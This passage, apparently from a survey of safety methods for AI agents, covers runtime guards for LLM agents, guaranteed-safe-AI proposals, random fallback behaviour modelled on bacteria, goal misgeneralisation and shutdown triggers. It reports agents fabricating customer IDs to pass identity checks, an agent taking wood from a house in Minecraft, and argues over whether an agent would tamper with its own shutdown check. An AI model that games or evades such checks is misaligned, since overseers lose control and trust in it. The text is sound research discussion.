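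In tests, AgentSpec prevented over 90% of unsafe code executions. It also stopped a simulated household robot from carrying out any hazardous instructions, such as pouring water onto a laptop, in all ten categories tested. Without AgentSpec, the robot carried out up to 79% of the hazardous instructions in a category. The robot's success rate on harmless tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. AgentSpec's rules also kept a simulated car within traffic law in all eight test scenarios.

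Wang and colleagues wrote these rules by hand from descriptions of the same risks used in the tests, so the results provide little evidence of how well the rules would handle risks nobody had described. Rules that OpenAI's o1 model wrote from a few examples caught 87% of the risky code and about 71% of the household hazards, and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios.

The laptop rule takes effect just before the robot pours, which is early enough because a robot holding a mug can stop. A rule that blocked the delivery robot only at the top step would be too late. AgentSpec's conditions can refer to what the agent has already done, but its rules don't compute which later states the agent can still avoid, so the person who writes the rules has to work that out.

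Checking actions one at a time can also miss harm that builds up over several. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an instruction hidden in an email or web page can steer an agent through a series of tool calls that each look ordinary. To catch this, the layer has to keep a trustworthy history of the calls.

Chen, Kang and Li (2025), in *ShieldAgent*, use another language model to extract rules from policy documents and translate them into temporal logic. Their program learns a weight for each rule and compares how well the rules hold with and without the action. It allows the action if the difference is above a threshold, an idea taken from barrier functions. On about 3,000 recorded runs of web agents under attack, it judged about 90% correctly and wrongly flagged about 5% of safe ones. When it supervised a live agent on a GitLab site, the share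 of successful tasks that complied with the site's policies rose from 23% to 51%. Weighted rules resemble penalties more than constraints. Chen and colleagues chose them because treating every extracted rule as absolute would block too many harmless actions.

*ProbGuard* (2025) adds prediction by learning a Markov chain, a model of how likely the agent is to move from one state to another. It uses this model to calculate the probability that the rest of the run will satisfy the safety rule, and intervenes if that probability is too low. It can therefore act before a violation is imminent, but its reliability depends on how well the learned probabilities match the agent's later behaviour.

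### Blocking an action and finishing the task

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for checking tool calls against exact rules about their sequence. In one example, a shop's agent must identify a customer before it looks up an order, and the order must belong to that customer. While the language model is writing a tool call, a solver tests whether adding the call to the history would break a rule, and if so, the model has to write a different one. With open-weight models, agents followed all the rules 38% of the time without a guard, 82% with AgentSpec and 100% with this method. With GPT-5, compliance rose from 84% to 100%, and the share of tasks completed within the rules rose from 66% to 71%.

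Blocking unsafe actions can leave the agent with no way to finish its task. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah and Sah (2026) tested two smaller models on simulated airline and retail requests. Their guard intercepted up to 94% of rule-breaking actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely. In many of the unsafe successes, the model got past the identity check by making up a customer ID. This resembles an optimiser moving to the nearest plan that a penalty doesn't cover, although the models may only have been guessing.

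He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, deal with this by checking the whole plan before the agent starts. For example, an airline's rules might say that an agent may cancel a booking only within 24 hours of its being made, and only after checking that the customer hasn't flown any part of it. The language model writes a plan with branches for the possible answers. A program called Dafny then tries to prove three things:

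- every tool call gets valid inputs;
- the plan can't get stuck partway;
- every path through the plan obeys the rules.

If the plan omits the check for flights already taken, the proof fails, and the model gets up to eight more attempts to repair the plan. During the task, a monitor checks every call again in case the model departs from its plan. When the monitor blocks a call, the plan shows the model what it can do instead.

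He and colleagues tested this on 207 tasks with four language models. These are the results for the strongest of them, Claude Opus 4.6, where "safe success" means completing the task without breaking a rule:

| Tasks | No guard: no violations / safe success | AgentSpec: no violations / safe success | Soteria: no violations / safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 82% / 52% | 86% / 56% | 100% / 88% |
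| Retail | 88% / 47% | 89% / 38% | 100% / 90% |
| Files and documents | 56% / 12% | 47% / 9% | 100% / 19% |

A working monitor scores 100% by design, because it blocks any call that would break the rules and the researchers used those same rules to count violations. They also corrected some rules and added missing ones while checking the results. Safe success is a better test, because an agent that did nothing would score zero. The increase on the airline and retail tasks suggests that a checked plan helps a model recover from a blocked action. On the file tasks, however, the model finished 30% of tasks without Soteria, counting runs that broke the rules, and 19% with it.

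The plan and the monitor do different jobs. In a separate test with two smaller models on the airline tasks, checked plans without the monitor left 20% and 42% of tasks with violations, and adding the monitor removed them all. The plan covers duties that blocking calls alone can't enforce. For example, one rule requires the agent to read a file back after writing it, and no single call breaks that rule. Soteria checks beforehand that every successful path includes the reading, and checks again when the agent tries to finish. Treating the end of the task as a deadline turns the duty into a safety property.

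### When the model is wrong or too small

All of these guarantees apply to the model, not directly to the world. Suppose a freshly mopped floor reduces the robot's braking from 1 m/s² to 0.8 m/s², so that it needs 2.5 metres to stop from 2 m/s. A filter that still assumes 1 m/s² may let the robot keep its speed until it is 2 metres from the top step. The robot will then reach the step at almost 0.9 m/s, even though it followed the filter exactly.

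A model can be accurate nearly everywhere and still be wrong in this way. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) points out that predictive accuracy alone doesn't establish that a world model is safe to plan with. The robot may predict its position correctly on thousands of dry trips, but the guarantee depends on how accurate its predictions are in the few metres in front of the stairs.

Designers also have to decide what happens when the environment does something the model rules out. In the game that Alshiekh and colleagues use, the agent counts as having won as soon as this happens, and the shield then permits every action. This makes sense mathematically because the proof no longer applies, but a robot on a wet floor especially needs protection then. Soteria instead stops the task if a tool returns a result that contradicts the tool's description. This works for software that can safely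 stop, but a moving robot needs a fallback prepared in advance.

The number of states is another obstacle. An office floor with 400 positions, four headings and five speeds gives 8,000 states, which a computer can handle easily. Each person who can stand in any of the 400 positions multiplies the number by 400, so two people bring it to 1.28 billion and a third to 512 billion. Designers can keep the number down by leaving out details that don't affect safety, as Alshiekh and colleagues did when they gave the car's shield only the side that was close to a wall. But a coarse model treats several situations as one state and allows only actions that are safe in all of them, so it also forbids some actions that would have been safe in the actual situation.

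The calculation also requires a definition of the forbidden states. "At the bottom of the stairs" is easy to define from the robot's position, but its model has no variable for "harm to people". The designer has to substitute something the model does contain, such as a minimum distance from anyone on the floor, and the guarantee then covers only that substitute. If the robot shuts the stair gate during a fire to avoid falling, it may block people's way out without entering a forbidden state.

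Translating rules from ordinary language is hard even in narrower settings. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies and concluded that translation is the main bottleneck. On one benchmark, language models translated descriptions into a standard planning language with the right meaning only 25% to 34% of the time. Kamath and colleagues report that leading models can write rules in their language, so the difficulty may depend on the notation and on how precise the original policy is. He and colleagues still checked every rule by hand, which took a few hours for each set of tasks and produced 24 to 41 formulas. However, an airline's cancellation policy is much more precise than most of what people mean by harm.

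### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this approach to advanced AI in general. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes that an AI system should come with a quantitative safety guarantee produced by three components. A world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides a proof or other strong assurance that the system meets the specification according to the model. The guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of a violation rather than a proof that none can occur.

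Most of the dispute is about the world model. A world model for an AI that gives medical advice or runs a laboratory would have to cover people and biology, which nobody can describe as exactly as a braking robot. Dalrymple and colleagues reply in part that the model has to include only the effects that matter for the specification, and that where those effects are uncertain, it can allow for more outcomes than are really possible.

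This works well for the mopped floor. If the designer assumes braking of only 0.5 m/s², the robot starts to slow down 4 metres from the stairs and is safe on both wet and dry floors. It works less well when the model has to allow for too many possibilities. If the model includes every possible reaction to a piece of medical advice, the AI may have no advice it can prove safe, just as the robot has no safe state if a trolley might appear anywhere. Limiting the probability of harm avoids this problem, but only if someone can justify the probabilities.

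There may also be a limit that better models can't remove. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that no fixed, sound proof system can verify every case when individual cases contain more information than the system can describe, however much computing power is available. This need not rule out the proposal, because designers can choose to deploy only AI systems simple enough to verify, though it is unclear how much such systems could do.

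*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists safety guaranteed by design as a priority but notes that suitable world models remain hard to build. It also describes a more modest route, in which an AI turns part of what it has learned into ordinary code that people can verify. It gives the analogy of a physicist who could write down an algorithm for steering a rocket but not the one they use to recognise their mother's face.

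By 2026 there were working small-scale systems. Soteria has all three components: its tool descriptions serve as a world model, its policy rules as a specification and Dafny as a verifier. But its model covers only bookings, orders and files, and it guarantees only that the agent follows the written policy, whether or not that policy is good for the customer. Dantas and colleagues, whose main search ended in May 2026, found no system that gave formally grounded guarantees for whole tasks. They gave the lowest certainty rating to the evidence for seven of the field's nine main claims, most of which rest on one or two studies in narrow domains.

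## Undirected behaviour when things go badly

An agent can get into trouble that its model doesn't cover. The delivery robot may find the stairs getting closer when its model predicts they will get further away, and any escape plan would rely on the same faulty model. One proposal is for the agent to carry on with what it is doing while the situation improves and otherwise switch to something else at random, which doesn't require an escape plan.

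This rule suits avoidance goals because it requires no destination. It also requires very little computing because the agent only has to measure how well things are going, remember the previous measurement and choose at random. Bacteria navigate with a version of it. Random actions are more dangerous in a planning agent because it can do far more to its surroundings than a bacterium can.

### Runs and tumbles

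The gut bacterium *E. coli* swims by rotating several thin filaments. When they turn anticlockwise, they form a bundle that drives the cell forward in a fairly straight "run". When they turn clockwise, the bundle comes apart, and the cell "tumbles" on the spot and ends up facing another way. According to *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria*, a run lasts about one second on average and a tumble about a tenth of a second. The average turn is 68° in a thin liquid. Completely random turns would average 90°, so the cell keeps some of its old heading.

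In 1972, Howard Berg and Douglas Brown published measurements from a microscope that followed single bacteria in three dimensions. Lecture notes from the Collège de France reproduce part of their paper. In uniform surroundings, a run was equally likely to end at any moment, however long it had lasted. When Berg and Brown added serine, a nutrient that attracts the bacteria, runs became much longer.

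*Quantitative Modeling of Escherichia coli Chemotactic Motion in Environments Varying in Space* reports that runs towards more of an attractant were longer than usual, while runs away from it were about as long as runs with no gradient. The bacteria therefore turned less often when conditions improved, and about as often as usual when they worsened. This doesn't quite match the common description of the rule as "turn when things get worse". A first-person account of the work, Atlas of Science's *How bacteria swim*, sums up the finding as "*E. coli* is an optimist." Abrupt changes can have a different effect. In 1972, Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland saw bacteria tumble more for a short time after a sudden drop in an attractant.

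Turning less often when things improve is enough to move a population of bacteria in the right direction, as Vladimirov, Lebiedz and Sourjik (2010), in *Predicted Auxiliary Navigation Mechanism of Peritrichously Flagellated Chemotactic Bacteria*, point out. Suppose a cell swims along a line at speed *v* and picks either direction with equal probability after each tumble. If good runs last *T*₊ seconds on average and bad runs *T*₋, its average speed in the good direction, ignoring the time spent tumbling, is

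*v* × (*T*₊ − *T*₋) / (*T*₊ + *T*₋).

If good runs lasted 1.5 seconds and bad ones 1 second (invented figures), the cell would advance at a fifth of its swimming speed. Swimming at 20 micrometres per second, it would take about 250 seconds to advance a millimetre, compared with 50 seconds if it swam straight there. The same mechanism works for harmful chemicals, because runs away from a repellent also become longer.

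### The rule on a line

Suppose the delivery robot is *k* steps from the top of the stairs and can move one step towards them or one step away. Its sensor gives a higher danger reading the closer it is to the stairs. After each step, the robot compares the new reading with the old one. If the reading has fallen, it takes another step in the same direction. Otherwise, it picks a direction at random.

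Once the robot takes a step away, it keeps going and is safe. It falls only if it picks the wrong direction *k* times in a row, which has a probability of

(½)ᵏ.

The risk is about 0.1% from ten steps away, 3% from five, and 50% from one, so the rule works well at a distance but becomes less reliable as the robot nears the edge, where reliability matters most.

In an open lobby, the robot can move in four directions, two of which run parallel to the stairs and leave the reading unchanged. These two don't alter the risk of falling, but they raise the average number of picks needed to find the way out from two to four. The extra time matters if a trolley is coming.

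The calculation assumes that the sensor responds immediately. If the reading takes three steps to catch up, the robot has to commit to each direction for three steps before it can tell whether it chose well. Starting nine steps from the edge, it falls if it makes three wrong choices in a row, so the risk rises from 0.2% to 12.5%.

The rule fails completely if the reading doesn't change with distance. Suppose the robot has only a fall detector, which reads zero everywhere except at the bottom of the stairs. The reading never improves, so the robot picks a new direction after every step. On a line, such a walk eventually reaches every point, including the top step. Many of the worst harms give no gradual warning. For example, an agent that deletes the only copy of a file gets no more warning one keystroke beforehand than an hour beforehand.

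### The homeostat and random reorganisation

In 1948 the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby demonstrated a machine that changed its own wiring until it became stable. His homeostat had four connected units, each with a movable magnet whose position affected the currents in the others. The aim was to keep every magnet near the middle of its range. If a magnet moved too far, its unit's switch stepped to the next of 25 settings, which changed how the unit responded to the others. If the magnet was still out of range a few seconds later, the switch stepped again. The switches stopped when all four magnets stayed near the middle.

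Ashby had filled in the settings from a table of random numbers, so the machine searched blindly through up to 390,625 (25⁴) combinations. When he reversed a connection or tied two magnets together, it could find a new combination that worked, without being given a plan for these faults.

The homeostat detected only whether a magnet was inside its limits, so unlike a bacterium, it didn't respond to gradual improvement. This kind of test makes large systems hard to repair. Suppose a machine has 20 settings, and each has an even chance of being right on each try. If the machine can detect only whether all 20 are right at once, it needs about a million tries on average. If it can test each setting separately and keep those that work, it needs about six. Ashby argued that large systems can adapt in a reasonable time only if their parts can settle more or less separately.

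The American control theorist William Powers applied a similar idea to people in *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973). He described a person as a set of control systems, each of which acts to keep some perception close to a reference value. He placed a process called reorganisation beneath these systems, where it monitors basic conditions such as body temperature. When these conditions stay away from their built-in reference values, reorganisation makes random changes to the control systems themselves. It continues until the conditions move closer to those values, and it doesn't have to identify which system was at fault.

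Powers and Richard Marken later compared this process with the bacterium's method. If a random change reduces the error, the system keeps changing in the same direction, and if the error grows, it picks a new direction at random. They also had people guide a spot on a screen to a target with a key that only sent the spot off in a new random direction. People could do this by pressing the key quickly when the spot moved away from the target and waiting when it approached.

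This kind of search gets slower as the number of adjustable settings grows. About half of small random changes are improvements, but most improve things only slightly. With 100 settings, a typical random change moves only about 8% as far in the best direction as a change of the same size made directly in that direction. Reorganisation can also damage what already works. If the delivery robot keeps getting stuck in the mail room and starts changing its control program at random, it may change the part that operates the brakes.

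### When to give up on a plan

In its general form, the proposal treats "going well" as an instruction to carry on and "going badly" as an instruction to choose something new but unspecified. This distinction changes what the agent does, but it requires a definition of "badly".

A sensible definition of "badly" is "worse than a new random plan would be on average". With the larger penalty for falling, the robot's four plans at reception were worth 4, 8, 6 and 0 points, for an average of 4.5. A robot that has settled on the plan worth 4 should therefore drop it and draw again, but it should keep the plan worth 6. If it redraws until it gets a plan above the average, it ends up with 6 or 8, each half the time. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change which plans it keeps, so the rule doesn't depend on where the zero point is.

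An ordinary planner would compare all four plans and take the one worth 8. Choosing a plan at random is useful only when the agent can't compare the plans beforehand, because its model is wrong or there are too many of them. The agent then has to try plans to find out how good they are, and trying a bad one can cause damage.

This definition also means that an agent in a terrible situation shouldn't necessarily act at random. Suppose the robot is sliding towards the stairs, and hard braking gives it one chance in three of stopping, while every other action gives it none. It should keep braking, because a random action would worsen its already poor chances, but a trigger that responds to danger alone would make it release the brake.

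### Freezing and fleeing

Animals in danger often don't act at random. *Values and actions in aversion* (Dayan and Seymour, 2009) describes responses that evolution has specified in advance. An animal doesn't have to learn these responses, but they are inflexible and can help, hinder or have no effect on its learned behaviour.

The response depends partly on how close the danger is. *Prospective and Pavlovian mechanisms in aversive behaviour* (Rigoli, Pezzulo and Dolan, 2016) cites experiments in which rats froze as soon as they noticed a signal they associated with an electric shock. Just before and after the shock, they jumped, bit and squealed. Rats explored cautiously when they faced no immediate threat but were in a new place or one where they had seen a predator.

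Rigoli and colleagues built a model in which two controllers compete. One predicts the likely result of each available action, and the other always produces the same response. This fixed response gets more weight when the threat is near or when the animal seems to have little control over it.

In one simulation, a rat could press a lever, pull a chain or do nothing. When a red light came on, pressing the lever always prevented a shock, and the rat learned to press it. When a black light came on, pulling the chain prevented the shock 20% of the time, and nothing else worked. So the rat was often shocked even when it pulled the chain. These shocks made it expect worse outcomes from the black light, which strengthened its tendency to freeze. Freezing always led to a shock, so its expectations got even worse.

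The researchers specified that freezing would never help, so the simulation shows only that such a vicious circle is possible. They do cite an experiment in which stronger shocks made animals less likely to press a bar to avoid them. A delivery robot could get into a similar circle if it always responded to danger by stopping, even in the path of rolling trolleys. Each collision would raise its estimate of the danger and make it stop sooner.

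If the simulated rat had chosen at random among its three options under the black light, it would have avoided about 7% of the shocks. That is worse than the 20% it could have avoided by always pulling the chain, but better than the zero it avoided by freezing. A fixed response is a good fallback for a danger that the designer understands, and a random one limits the loss when the designer has misjudged the danger. Random movement is also hard for a pursuer to predict, which helps a hare escape, but this advantage is irrelevant to a robot near a staircase because nothing is chasing it.

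### Incoherent failure and competent failure

The strongest reason to want undirected behaviour in an AI system is that directed behaviour can be worse. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) studied an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in a simulated landscape. The correct order changed each round, and the agent gained reward for each correct sphere and lost reward for each wrong one. During training, it often had a partner that visited the spheres in the correct order, and it learned to follow that partner.

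The researchers then replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it just as skilfully and collected one penalty after another. Its total reward was far below zero, while doing nothing or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1. When the researchers instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map, where it gained nothing but incurred few penalties.

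Shah and colleagues call the first kind of failure goal misgeneralisation, because the agent kept its skills but used them for the wrong goal. They argue that a capable system can do much more damage this way than by breaking down. The agent could observe its own rewards, so it had the information to notice the problem. The researchers wanted it to follow the partner until the first penalty and then explore, which is close to the random rule.

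Random movement was harmless in this simulation mainly because the researchers set it up so that nothing in the landscape could break and wandering seldom lost the agent more than it gained. In another of their simulations, an agent earned rewards by chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly when fewer were left. At first it acted randomly and rarely chopped any, so the forest stayed close to full. As it became more skilful, it usually cut down every tree and then earned almost nothing for a long time before learning restraint. In a version where the forest could never grow back once every tree was gone, the agent still cut them all down.

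Both simulations support the claim that incompetence can be safer than misdirected skill. The second also shows that the random rule can start too late. The agent's rewards rose while it cut down the forest, so by its own measure things were going well until the damage was done.

### Gambling near ruin

A competent agent in a bad situation may become more reckless while remaining fully directed. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, analyse agents that have a budget and must stop when it reaches zero. Rewards add to the budget and losses reduce it, but an agent can't lose more than it has. With a budget of *b*, an outcome worth *R* therefore counts as

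max(*R*, −*b*).

In one example, the agent can take a silver coin worth exactly $1 or flip a gold coin that wins or loses $10 with equal probability. The silver coin is better on average. But if the agent has only $1 and one round left, it can lose only that $1. The gold coin then looks worth ½ × 10 − ½ × 1, or $4.50, so the agent flips it. With $1 and three rounds left, the expected final budget is about $6.88 if the agent starts with the gold coin and $6.50 if it starts with the silver one.

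An agent with many rounds ahead becomes cautious instead, because if it went broke early it would lose all its later winnings. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that agents with a small enough budget gamble near the end, and that agents with a large enough budget choose whatever is best on average. Under certain conditions, agents with a small budget and many rounds left choose the option most likely to keep them going. Similarly, if a fall would put the delivery robot permanently out of service, it takes the risky shortcut only when it has few deliveries left.

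Suppose the agent's owner has to pay the full loss. In the last round with $1 left, the gold coin is then worth nothing to the owner on average, and the silver coin is worth $1. An agent that chose between the coins at random would be worth 50 cents to the owner on average, more than an agent that correctly calculates what is best for itself and takes the gold coin. This small case fits the argument that undirected behaviour can do less harm than competent pursuit of the wrong goal.

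A larger penalty doesn't solve the problem. In another example, an AI assistant has a budget of 10 points of goodwill and loses 100 if it seriously annoys the user. The assistant counts this as a loss of only 10, because the user will leave when its goodwill runs out, and it would count a penalty of a million the same way. Rewarding an alternative that can't lead to the bad outcome, such as asking the user for more detail, can work. If the limit on the agent's losses is only a feature of how the program keeps score, the designer could also remove it.

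Jarne Ornia and colleagues also gave the coin problem to five language models, with a budget of $1. With ten rounds to play, all five chose the silver coin. With three rounds, the three reasoning models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3) chose the gold coin when told to think as long as they needed, and the silver coin when told to think as little as possible. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the silver coin. The researchers present this as a qualitative check, not a measurement. The prompt told the models to maximise expected returns, and o3 explicitly assumed that bankruptcy would cancel any remaining debt. Its choice therefore came from arithmetic and its reading of the rules, and doesn't show that being close to ruin changed how it behaves in general.

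The same distinction matters for any internal states in language models that resemble distress. Such a state could make a model's choices more random, or it could leave the model just as competent but more willing to cheat or gamble. Only the first would be undirected behaviour. To tell the two effects apart, researchers would have to strengthen or weaken the state inside the model while keeping the task the same, and see which actions changed. The coin test varied only the instructions and the number of rounds.

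### Dithering and lasting detours

An agent that keeps reconsidering its plan may never reach its goal. *The Irrational Machine* (Howard, 2025) catalogues 14 ways a robot on a simulated grid can behave unproductively. Several look random but come from fixed rules. For example, if two corridors differ in path cost by about 1% and the robot replans at every step, tiny changes in its estimates can send it back and forth between the two entrances.

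In one of Howard's examples, a robot always moves to the neighbouring square with the lowest fear value. It starts on square A, which has a value of 0.1, and moves to square B, which has a value of 0.3, because A's other two neighbours have values of 0.9. B's other neighbours have values of 0.4, so the robot returns to A. It keeps moving between the two squares indefinitely and never reaches its goal.

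A random move would eventually break this loop, but Howard recommends remedies that require no randomness. The robot commits to a plan for several steps and replaces it only if

cost of new plan ≤ cost of current plan − Δ,

where Δ is the smallest saving that justifies a switch. It can break the commitment if the risk exceeds a set limit, if another plan becomes much better or if it observes something new. Howard also recommends averaging out brief changes in how heavily the robot weighs risk. Otherwise, a near miss can send it to the safe route, and it will return to the risky one as soon as the memory fades.

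These remedies also apply to the random rule. A robot that picked a new direction every tenth of a second would mostly jitter in place. Bacteria avoid this because a run normally lasts ten times as long as a tumble, which gives the cell time to detect whether its new direction is better. The trigger also needs two thresholds, so that the agent starts acting randomly when danger reaches a high level and stops only when it has fallen well below that level.

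Howard also describes a failure that commitment doesn't fix. A robot that learns from a bad experience to associate a place with harm can keep making long detours around it, even when it can see the whole map and a safe direct route exists, because the learned fear outweighs the extra distance. Howard compares this to a phobia and argues that small repairs to the robot's planner aren't enough. As a remedy, Howard proposes testing robots in artificial worlds that a program has evolved to bring out such behaviour.

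Most of the examples in Howard's catalogue are constructed, so they show how these failures can arise but not how often they do. The phobic detours are still a problem for the random rule. A robot on a long detour is getting steadily closer to its goal and further from what it avoids, so it has no sign that things are going badly.

### Random choices among powerful tools

A bacterium can only swim, and the program in Xu's tests could act at random safely because it had a single button in a simulation. An agent with access to a company's computers can do far more. Suppose it has 50 tools, one of which permanently deletes the customer records. If it calls tools at random, it has a 51% chance of deleting the records within 35 calls.

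The effect of random behaviour depends on where in the agent the randomness enters. A robot that sends random signals to its wheels will mostly jitter, while one that picks a random plan and carries it out well might lock a random door or take the parcel to a random room. The second robot is competently pursuing a random goal, so it loses much of the safety that Shah and colleagues found in incoherent behaviour. Randomising only the smallest movements has less effect, but it is also much less likely to get the robot out of trouble. If only one action in 1,000 would shut the stair gate, a robot that has time for five random actions before the trolley arrives has about a 0.5% chance of shutting it.

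A designer can reduce the danger by having the agent choose at random only among actions that keep it inside the safe set. In the six-state model of the office floor, a robot in the corridor that chooses at random among all its actions has an even chance of driving onto the slippery slope. With the restriction, it can wander between reception, the mail room and the corridor indefinitely without falling.

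With this restriction, the agent needs a model again, and a faulty model may be why it is in trouble. But the restriction depends only on where the hazards are and how well the robot can brake, while an escape plan may also depend on where people are going and which doors are open. A robot that has lost track of the people can therefore still move safely at random near the charger, as long as it knows where the stairs are and so can avoid going over the edge.

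## Stopping, doing nothing and handing over

A designer can choose a fallback in advance so that the agent does not act at random. The fallback needs a trigger that fires in time, an action that does less damage than carrying on, and some assurance that the agent can still take that action when the trigger fires. For example, a robot with excellent brakes will still fall down the stairs if it detects them too late, or if it is already moving too fast to stop.

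### When to stop

The easiest trigger to program is the absence of a permitted plan, but it works only when the agent can tell that it is stuck. A robot with an out-of-date map will find a plan that looks permitted and follow it.

An uncertainty trigger can catch some of these cases. For example, the designer could train five models on different samples of past trips and stop the robot when their predictions disagree. But if every past trip was on a dry floor, all five models may make the same wrong prediction about a wet one. A test for unfamiliar input instead compares the current sensor readings with past ones, whatever the models predict. A shiny floor would trigger this test if the camera had never recorded one before.

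Unfamiliar readings are common, however, and most are harmless. Suppose the robot has 100 sensors, and each reads within its usual range 99.9% of the time. If the sensors vary independently, about 9.5% of checks will find at least one unusual reading. A robot that checked once a second and stopped whenever it found one would stop about every ten seconds.

How sensitive the trigger should be depends on the stakes. If a plan gains *V* points when it goes well and loses *H* when it goes badly, and stopping is worth nothing, the robot should stop when the chance of harm is above

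*V* / (*V* + *H*).

With a delivery worth 8 points and a fall that costs 5,000, the threshold is about 0.16%.

A trigger can be worth having even if most of the stops it causes are needless. Suppose 10 of the robot's next 10,000 plans would end in a fall. The trigger stops 9 of these, but it also stops 5% of the harmless plans, which is about 500, or roughly 55 needless stops for every fall prevented. The robot loses about 4,000 points in missed deliveries but avoids losing 45,000 to falls. If a fall lost it only 100 points, the trigger would prevent just 900 points of losses, and the robot would do better without it. These figures leave out any harm the robot does by stopping, such as blocking the corridor.

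Language models that answer questions face the same choice. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses *L* points and "I don't know" scores zero, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above *L*/(1 + *L*). For *L* = 9, that is 90%. If a test takes no points off for wrong answers, the model scores best by guessing whenever it is unsure. To apply the rule, the model must estimate its own reliability. A model that puts its chance of being right at 95% when it is actually 70% will keep answering and lose two points per question on average.

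### Checks that the planner does not see

An agent can be confident, in a familiar situation and following all its rules, and still have a plan that its designer would hate. *Detect Goodhart and shut down*, a post on an AI safety forum, proposes a trigger for shutting down in this case. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people optimise for it. A similar problem occurs when machine-learning models fit their training data too closely. Researchers detect this by testing the model on data held back from training, called the validation set.

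To hold back part of a goal, the designer first has to specify more than the agent strictly needs. In the post's coffee example, the target goal is that the user has hot coffee on the desk in five minutes. The planner works on that alone. The validation goal, which the planner doesn't see, includes these requirements:

- nothing makes a loud noise in the house;
- the number of people in the house stays the same;
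- people nearby spend about as much money as usual;
- the water comes from the kettle in the kitchen, and the coffee from the cupboard.

A plan that passes these checks when the planner wasn't optimising for them is probably an ordinary way of making coffee. If a plan fails them, the designer has to rework the goal. According to the post, reworking the goal until some plan passes in effect trains the planner on the validation set. A planner capable enough to include the checks in its model of the world is a bigger problem, because it will plan around them as it would any other obstacle.

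For such planners, the post suggests making the check part of what the agent wants. Let *g* be the target goal, *q* the validation goal and *h* the statement "*g* is correctly specified". The agent's overall objective is then "*g* if *h* is true, otherwise shut down". It works like this:

1. The agent doesn't know whether *h* is true, so it has a reason to find out.
2. It simulates a planner that pursues only *g* and believes its plan will go straight into action.
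3. It checks whether the simulated plan would also satisfy *q*.
4. If so, the agent goes on to pursue *g*. If not, it shuts down.

The simulated planner must not learn about the check, or it will design its plan to pass it. According to the post, this is feasible because game-playing programs already simulate opponents without difficulty.

An example with invented numbers illustrates why the agent should want an accurate check of *h*. Suppose *h* is as likely to be true as false. The agent earns 10 points for pursuing *g* when *h* is true or for shutting down when *h* is false, and nothing otherwise. It averages 5 points if it always pursues *g*, and 10 if it checks *h* accurately first. If it rigs the check to pass, it learns nothing about *h* and averages 5 again, so it has no more reason to do this than a patient has to tamper with a medical test.

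The argument fails if the agent's program treats *h* as whatever result the check records, because the agent can alter that record. As a precaution, the post suggests making the shutdown branch worth more than the other. An agent that alters the record will then do so to bring about shutdown, which makes the agent useless but harmless.

One commenter objects that clever solutions and exploits have the same structure, and that people call a surprising plan clever when they like how it turned out. If so, a check that blocks exploits will also block welcome surprises. The post's author replies that an exploit uses a gap between the stated goal and what people want, so the validation goal should contain only things they want. The coffee list doesn't fully meet this standard. The user wants a quiet house, but the kettle is only a guess about how the plan will go, and requiring it would rule out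 a good coffee machine. The commenter accepts redundant checks as good conservative design, as long as people respond to a shutdown by finding out what was wrong with the goal.

Another commenter doubts that the agent will leave the check alone. To be useful, the agent must prefer some plan A+ to a worse plan A. If it can rank every pair of outcomes consistently, it must also prefer A+ to shutting down, or shutting down to A, and either preference could give it a reason to influence the check's result. The author answers that a patient also prefers one result to another, but still wants to know the truth to decide what to do next. This answer depends on whether designers can build *h* into an agent as a fact that its actions cannot change, which the author concedes could be very difficult in an advanced AI.

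Held-back checks may be useful well before that. A third commenter mentions that Claude Sonnet, asked to collect wood in the game *Minecraft*, took it from someone's house. A held-back check that buildings stay intact would have caught this, even if the agent didn't want the check.

### Doing nothing as a permanent option

The simplest action a trigger can call is the null action. In one proposal, an AI rates how closely each possible action matches a list of warning signs, such as causing destruction or doing something the supervisor would dislike. The AI may take an action only if the match is below 1% for every sign. The null action is exempt, so the AI does nothing if every other action fails the test.

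The rule has two drawbacks. People must keep the AI away from jobs in which inaction does harm, such as running an electricity grid or driving a car. These are some of the jobs that most need a good fallback, though designers could leave them to narrower systems for the time being. The AI may also never do anything. If a harmless plan has a 5% chance of failing each test, and the tests are independent, 36% of harmless plans will pass 20 tests, but only 0.6% will pass 100. To escape this paralysis, the AI needs a way to find out whether a suspicious-looking plan is acceptable, such as asking its supervisor.

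The AI could also consider more plans until one passes, but an AI that searches for passing plans tends to find ones that pass the tests when they shouldn't. The list is therefore more useful as a filter for plans the AI generates in some other way. The coffee planner doesn't see its validation goal for the same reason.

"Doing nothing" needs a definition too, and whether stopping is safe depends on the agent's state when it stops. If the delivery robot sends no new signals to its wheels, it may keep rolling. A program that stops halfway through moving customer records may have deleted the old copy without having written the new one.

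### Keeping the fallback available

An agent can make sure of this by checking, before each step, that it will still have a working fallback afterwards. The procedure has three parts:

1. Predict every state that the next step of the plan could lead to.
2. Check that the fallback would work from each of them.
3. If it would, take the step. If not, carry out the fallback now.

If the robot has a working fallback at the start, it always has one, because it never takes a step that would leave it without one. Suppose it is driving towards the stairs at 2 m/s, can brake at 1 m/s² and checks its plan every half second. It covers 1 metre between checks and then needs 2 more to stop, so it may continue only if it is at least 3 metres away. At 2.5 metres it brakes at once and stops half a metre short of the stairs.

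Checking only one fallback from a few states is much easier than computing the whole safe set, but it is also more restrictive. The robot will brake even when it could have safely turned aside, because turning wasn't the fallback it checked.

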